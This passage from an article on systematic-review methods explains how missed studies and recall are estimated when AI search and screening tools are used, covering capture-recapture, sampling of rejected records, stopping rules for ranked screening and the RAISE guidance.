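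Recall is 95% in both cases, but only the second search exaggerates the benefit. The error is small here because there are many trials of equal size. Suppose instead that there are only 20 trials. Nineteen have 100 patients each and find a 10-point improvement, and one has 1,900 patients and finds none. The average weighted by number of patients is 5 points. A search that misses the large trial still has 95% recall, but it doubles the estimated benefit to 10 points.

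An agent's search can become one-sided even when the evidence is available. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, explain that an early paper supporting a claim can lead an agent to write similar queries, open more supporting papers and stop before it reaches the contrary evidence. They tested two small open models on 200 questions from systematic reviews, with an average of 16 candidate studies per question. The agents opened one study per round for up to four rounds, so they read only a fraction of the evidence.

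The researchers scored each study from −1 to 1 according to which side of the question it supported. They showed the agents the same candidate studies in two orders, with either supporting or opposing studies first in the search results. The average score of the studies that the agents opened differed by 0.24 between the two orders. This is close to a worst case, because real search engines don't sort papers by their findings, and the order could skew an agent's selection less if it read more of the results. A statistical correction reduced the difference to 0.15, but it requires a fixed list of candidates and a record of how likely the agent was to open each one.

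### Lower recall in rapid reviews

The argument for accepting lower recall in rapid reviews is that delay can harm patients. Lau and Golder note that a traditional review can take 6 to 18 months, during which patients may receive treatment based on outdated guidelines. If a faster search finds most of the trials and those trials agree, waiting for the rest may do more harm than missing them. The experiment by Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues supports this view, since shorter searches very rarely reversed a conclusion.

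However, the 2% counts only reviews whose conclusions were reversed. It excludes reviews that could no longer reach a conclusion or became less certain of it, and either could change what a doctor or a ministry decides. The experiment also used conventional database searches, so it provides little evidence about a tool with a recall of 40%, especially if the tool tends to miss a particular kind of study. The World Bank argues that an answer on whether school meals raise attendance should rest on every trial that tested them, because leaving some out can bias the answer without anyone noticing.

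Tay thinks moderate recall is enough for the background section of a paper, but that a systematic review needs high recall. Missed studies also matter more when few exist. A search that finds 85 of 100 similar trials will usually give a good estimate of a treatment's main effect. The same recall is much riskier for a rare side effect reported in only two trials, and a claim that no trial exists is wrong if the search has missed even one.

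## How missed sources are detected when no complete list exists

A team with a new question has no complete list of relevant studies to check a tool's results against, and average recall in other reviews is a poor guide to what the tool will miss. In the 2017 study by Bramer and colleagues, searching Embase, MEDLINE and Google Scholar retrieved 96% of the references overall, but a single review still had a 33% chance of missing more than 5% of its references.

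When no complete list exists, a review team can look for gaps in its own results. Re-reading rejected records reveals only screening errors, so the team needs relevant papers from another source to find studies the search never retrieved.

### Testing a search with known papers

In a known-item test, a searcher collects relevant papers from elsewhere, such as an expert's files or an older review, and sets them aside while writing the query. The searcher then counts how many of them the search retrieves. If it retrieves 18 of 20, its estimated recall is 90%, with a confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. The searcher can then improve the query by checking which group of terms failed to match the two missing papers. After that change, the same 20 papers no longer test the query fairly.

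*An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* (2006) tested three search filters for randomised trials against 1,456 trials in MEDLINE that 105 reviews had included. The filters found 98%, 94% and 91% of them, but in one review they missed 10, 16 and 23 trials. If the original reviewers had used similar filters, the test overstated recall, because trials that the filters miss would have been less likely to be in the test set.

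A similar bias arises when the known papers are the famous ones. Suppose a field has 40 well-known relevant papers and 60 obscure ones, and a search finds 38 of the well-known papers and 36 of the obscure ones. Its recall is 74%, but estimated from the well-known papers alone, it would be about 95%.

Reading journals issue by issue, which librarians call handsearching, produces a less biased test set because it doesn't depend on keywords or fame. It is slow, however. According to *Searching and reporting in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews*, only about half of the reviews it examined from 2017 onwards had used handsearching. (The Campbell Collaboration publishes reviews of social policy.)

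### Citation chasing and a second search

Citation chasing can find a paper whose wording the query didn't anticipate, and it can turn up a wrongly rejected paper again so that it can be reconsidered. The scoping review by Hirt and colleagues found 47 studies that assessed citation chasing, and 96% of them reported some benefit.

*Conduct and reporting of citation searching in Cochrane systematic reviews* found that 87% of a sample of Cochrane reviews had searched citations backward, through reference lists, but only 9% had searched forward. A reference list can't lead to a paper published after it, so backward searching is weakest for recent studies. Neither direction will find a trial that has no citation links to the papers already found, which is most likely for unpublished work or research in another discipline. *A comparison of results of empirical studies of supplementary search techniques*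 (Cooper, Booth and colleagues, 2017) describes the resources that supplementary search methods require as less certain than their benefits.

A second search, with different words or databases, doesn't depend on those links. For *Modular literature review*, researchers ran 29 extra searches and found 25 records. Fifteen were ineligible, two were already in the review, and four were in the reference lists of eligible articles. The other four were real omissions:

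- A screener had wrongly rejected one record.
- One record did not mention that the study had a control group.
- One abstract left out the relevant outcomes, although the full article reported them.
- One record described an ongoing study that the original search had missed for no apparent reason.

The researchers also asked an international panel of experts to name missing studies, and the review already included every study the panel suggested. This suggests that the review covered well-known work, but experts may not know the obscure papers either.

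An AI search assistant can also serve as the second search, as Elicit's eleven extra articles in Lau and Golder's test showed.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many papers neither found. Ecologists developed it to count animals, and health researchers use it to find gaps in official records. *No one data source captures all*, for example, used it to estimate maternal deaths in an Indonesian province.

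Suppose one search finds 50 relevant papers and another finds 40, with 30 papers in common. Together they found 50 + 40 − 30 = 60 papers. The first search's 50 papers can serve as a known-item test for the second search, which found 30 of them, or 60%. If the second search also found 60% of all relevant papers, the total is 40 / 0.6, or about 67, so both searches missed about 7.

Write n₁ and n₂ for the number of papers that each search found, m for the number in both, and N for the unknown total. The assumption is that the second search finds the same share of the first search's papers as of all relevant papers:

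m / n₁ = n₂ / N, so N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

With small numbers, researchers often use Chapman's version, which appears in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In the example, this gives an estimated total of about 66 papers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60, the number already found, to about 74, so 0 to about 14 papers could be missing.

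The independence assumption fails when both searches tend to find the same papers. Suppose there are 100 relevant papers, of which the searches find 50 and 40. If the searches were independent, the second would find 40% of the first search's papers, so the overlap would be 20 and the formula would give 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. But if both tend to find famous papers with clear abstracts, the overlap might be 30, and the estimate falls to 67. The searches have then found 60 different papers between them, so the team believes it has missed 7 when it has missed 40. The confidence interval doesn't account for this error, because its calculation also assumes independence.

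This makes the method risky for comparing Elicit, Undermind and Consensus, which largely share a database. A Boolean search and a semantic search of different databases are a better pair, though both can still miss papers with uninformative abstracts. Two searches can also overlap less than independent ones would, for instance if one covers English journals and the other mostly Chinese ones, so the formula overestimates the total. Irrelevant papers on one list also raise the estimate, so people have to check both lists by the same criteria.

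The formula also works on Lau and Golder's counts. The original reviews contained 195 relevant articles, Elicit kept 81, and 70 were in both, which gives an estimated total of 226. Together they had 206 different articles, so about 20 more would be missing from both. The original reviews' recall would then be 86% instead of 95%, and Elicit's would be 36% instead of 39%. Both figures could be lower still if the reviewers and Elicit tended to miss the same articles.

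### Re-reading a sample of the rejects

A person can check a screening tool by re-reading a random sample of the records it rejected. Suppose a tool keeps 60 relevant studies and rejects 9,000 records, and someone re-reads 300 of the rejects and finds nothing relevant. If 1% of the rejects were relevant, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.99 to the 300th power is 0.049). So at 95% confidence, as many as about 90 relevant studies could remain among the 9,000, and recall could be as low as 60 / 150 = 40%.

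If K relevant records remain among N rejects, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is approximately:

(1 − n / N)^K

To establish 95% recall in the example, the team has to rule out four or more missed studies, since finding 60 of 63 studies is 95.2% recall and finding 60 of 64 is 93.8%. Setting K to 4 and the chance to 5% gives n = 4,744, more than half of the rejects. The table gives the sample sizes for lower targets, with reading time at one minute per record. A sample establishes its target only if every record in it is irrelevant.

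| Recall to establish | Missed studies to rule out | Rejects to re-read | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 or more | about 4,700 | 79 |
| 90% | 7 or more | about 3,100 | 52 |
| 80% | 16 or more | about 1,500 | 26 |
| 60% | 41 or more | about 630 | 11 |
| 40% | 91 or more | about 290 | 5 |

A low rate of relevant records among the rejects can be misleading, as Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) point out in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*. Suppose a tool kept 60 relevant studies, and 2% of the records it rejected are also relevant. If it rejected 1,000 records, it missed 20 relevant studies and has a recall of 75%, but if it rejected 9,000, it missed 180 and has a recall of 25%.

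Some recent reviews have checked the records they rejected, as Zabaleta and Lin did with their sample of 500. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) used a rule that kept 1,870 records and rejected 840. A rater who didn't know the rule's decisions then judged 120 records from each group. The published percentages imply that 75 of the 120 kept records and 11 of the 120 rejected ones were eligible, which gives a recall of 87.2% within the sample. But the sample contained a much larger share of the rejected records than of the kept ones. Scaling both groups to their full size gives a recall of 93.8%, with an estimated 77 eligible records lost. The researchers relied on citation chasing to recover them.

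The same scaling matters in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review about software testing. Claude Opus 4.8 kept 178 of 2,245 records, and people checked all 178 and a sample of the 2,067 rejects. The reported recall of 99.1% (114 of 115 relevant records) covers only the records people checked. If they had sampled a tenth of the rejects at random, the one miss would represent about ten among all the rejects, and overall recall would be about 92%.

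The person re-reading the sample can also make mistakes. In the comparison by Figalová and colleagues, all four original screenings rejected the same 209 records, but a later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of them. The researchers rechecked those 13 and found that 11 were clearly irrelevant and two should have gone on to full-text reading.

### When to stop reading a ranked list

A reviewer using a list ranked by a program such as ASReview may find nearly every relevant study early and then read thousands of irrelevant records. The ranking saves time only if the reviewer stops before the end, without knowing whether any relevant studies remain.

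A common rule is to stop screening after 50 irrelevant records in a row. Across 21 data sets, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen found that this rule saved 41% of the reading on average but missed a 95% recall target in 39% of simulated runs. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in some data sets recall was as low as 53% in the worst 5% of runs. A long run of irrelevant records may mean only that the program has found the relevant records on one topic or in one style of wording and does not yet recognise another.

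Estimating the total number of relevant records from an initial random sample is also unreliable. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen give the example of 20,000 records, 500 of them relevant, and a sample of 1,000. A reviewer who stops after finding 95% of the estimated total will stop too early 48% of the time. In another 29% of cases, the estimate is so high that the reviewer never reaches the target and reads everything.

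One rule uses a statistical test to decide when a reviewer can stop screening. The reviewer first reads records in ranked order, then switches to a random sample of the unread ones. The program repeatedly calculates the probability of finding so few relevant records in that sample if recall were still below the target. When that probability falls below 5%, the reviewer can stop. Another version treats the latest ranked records as if they were a random sample. This is usually cautious, because ranked records should be more likely to be relevant than the unread ones. The ranked version saved 17% of the reading on average and missed the recall target in about 1% of runs. The random version saved 15% and missed the target in about 3%.

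Both versions require much more reading when few studies are relevant. In one data set, 47 of 5,999 papers were relevant, and the program had found 45 of them (96%) with 5,029 records still unread. To confirm 95% recall, the reviewer would have had to rule out three or more relevant papers among the unread records, which takes reading a random sample of about 3,200 and finding none relevant. In a data set with 240 relevant papers, the reviewer had to rule out 13 or more among 3,369 records, which takes a sample of only about 700.

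Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, compared 15 stopping methods on 81 data sets. Only the Callaghan and Müller-Hansen rule reliably met its recall target, and it tended to stop late. The second-best method usually avoided stopping too early, but in about half of the simulations it never stopped at all. Müller-Hansen co-authored the comparison, though the team has published its code so that others can repeat it. In another method, reviewers mix known relevant papers into the pile and screen until they reach them. This gives sound estimates, but the reviewers have to find those papers first.

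A language model that only answers "include" or "exclude" doesn't rank the records it excludes. The test based on random records still works in this case, because it doesn't depend on how the screener made its decisions. If the model screened badly, the team has to read more records, but the test still protects against low recall.

### Why a result count says little

Some AI search tools now display a large count of results "considered" beside the few they return. Tay tried a new search feature in the digital library JSTOR that showed 52 results selected from 10,526. A user could easily take this to mean that the software had found 10,526 matching papers and correctly rejected all but 52.

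As Tay explains in *The Return of the Hit Count in academic AI search* (2026), a semantic search has no natural boundary between matches and non-matches. A record either satisfies a Boolean query or doesn't, so a database can count the matches exactly. A semantic search scores every record, so in a database of 50 million papers, all 50 million match to some degree, and the software must cut the list off somewhere. The 10,526 is most likely the number of candidates the software gathered before choosing the best. If the developers doubled the limit on candidates, the count could double without the search finding any additional relevant papers.

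Searchers can use a Boolean count to judge whether a query is probably too broad or too narrow, though the count doesn't measure recall either. The team can also export every match and screen it. When a product lists only 52, nobody can screen the other 10,474 unless the product releases them.

### What the RAISE guidance requires

Most published evaluations of AI tools use none of these checks, because they score the tool against finished reviews. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), a typical example, reports a recall of 94% to 100% for Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview on five old data sets, with four relevant records missed. *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* (2026) borrowed parts of a published stopping procedure but still tested them on a finished review.

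Guidance called RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis) sets out when a team should test a tool on its own review. More than 30 people from evidence organisations contributed to it, according to Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. The 2026 edition sorts uses of AI into five categories, which Cochrane reproduces on its website:

| Category | What the team has to do | Example |
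|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Acknowledge and allow for limitations and biases | Exploring the literature with an AI search agent |
| Human verification required | Check the output, usually by reading all of it | Drafting a protocol |
| Requires validation within the review | Test the tool on this review and judge its performance adequate | Screening abstracts |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Refine the output extensively, or use it only in addition to established methods | Drafting a full Boolean query |
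| Not acceptable for use | Do not rely on the output | Combining results across studies with a language model |

The last two examples come from Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a vendor's own reading of the guidance.

The first category's label could mislead readers because RAISE accepts agents such as Undermind, Elicit and Asta Find Papers for getting an early sense of the literature, but says they should not be part of any formal evidence retrieval. Nested Knowledge interprets the guidance on AI search in general as also allowing AI search to supplement a traditional search, which is closer to what Lau and Golder recommend.

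Screening falls under "validation within the review". People could screen a random sample of the review's own records without seeing the tool's decisions, then count how many relevant records the tool rejected. Flemyng, in *Right tool, right job* (2026), advises teams to set their threshold before the test, though she acknowledges that reviewers have not agreed on what is good enough. Cochrane's CESAR study is a large example of such testing. Flemyng also says teams may reject a tool if its performance claims rest solely on the developer's own studies. That would count against relying on the 95% search recall that Elicit staff helped measure.

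A small validation sample can detect only large failures. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) suggests a pilot of 50 to 100 studies, followed by spot checks of records on which all the screeners agree. If 3% of records are relevant, a sample of 100 will contain about three relevant ones. Establishing 95% recall requires 72 relevant records, which would take a sample of about 2,400.

### Whether the checks cost too much

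These checks can use up much of the time that a tool saves. In the example with 9,000 rejects, confirming 95% recall takes 79 hours, while one person could read all 9,000 in 150 hours. Nested Knowledge reports that RAISE acknowledges this drawback for ranked screening. Flemyng accepts that a tool that slows the work may not be worth using.

The team saves more time compared with Cochrane's usual double screening, which would take about 300 hours in the example. Even if two people re-read the sample, they would save almost half of the work. The checks take less work on broad topics, where there are more relevant studies and a team can miss several without falling below its target. On narrow topics, the team may save very little.

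Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, found that a larger sample reduced the total reviewing effort in almost all scenarios. A small sample gives an imprecise estimate of recall, so a safe stopping rule has to keep the reviewer reading well past the recall target.

*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) proposes ending screening when the records already read contain enough information for a decision, whatever the recall. On reviews of diagnostic tests, its two methods greatly reduced the reading, and in most cases the conclusions remained consistent with the full evidence. That may be enough for a rapid review, but a team can't tell whether its own review is one of the exceptions. Callaghan and colleagues accept that some teams will stop because they run out of time or money, but want them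 to report how many relevant studies they may have missed.
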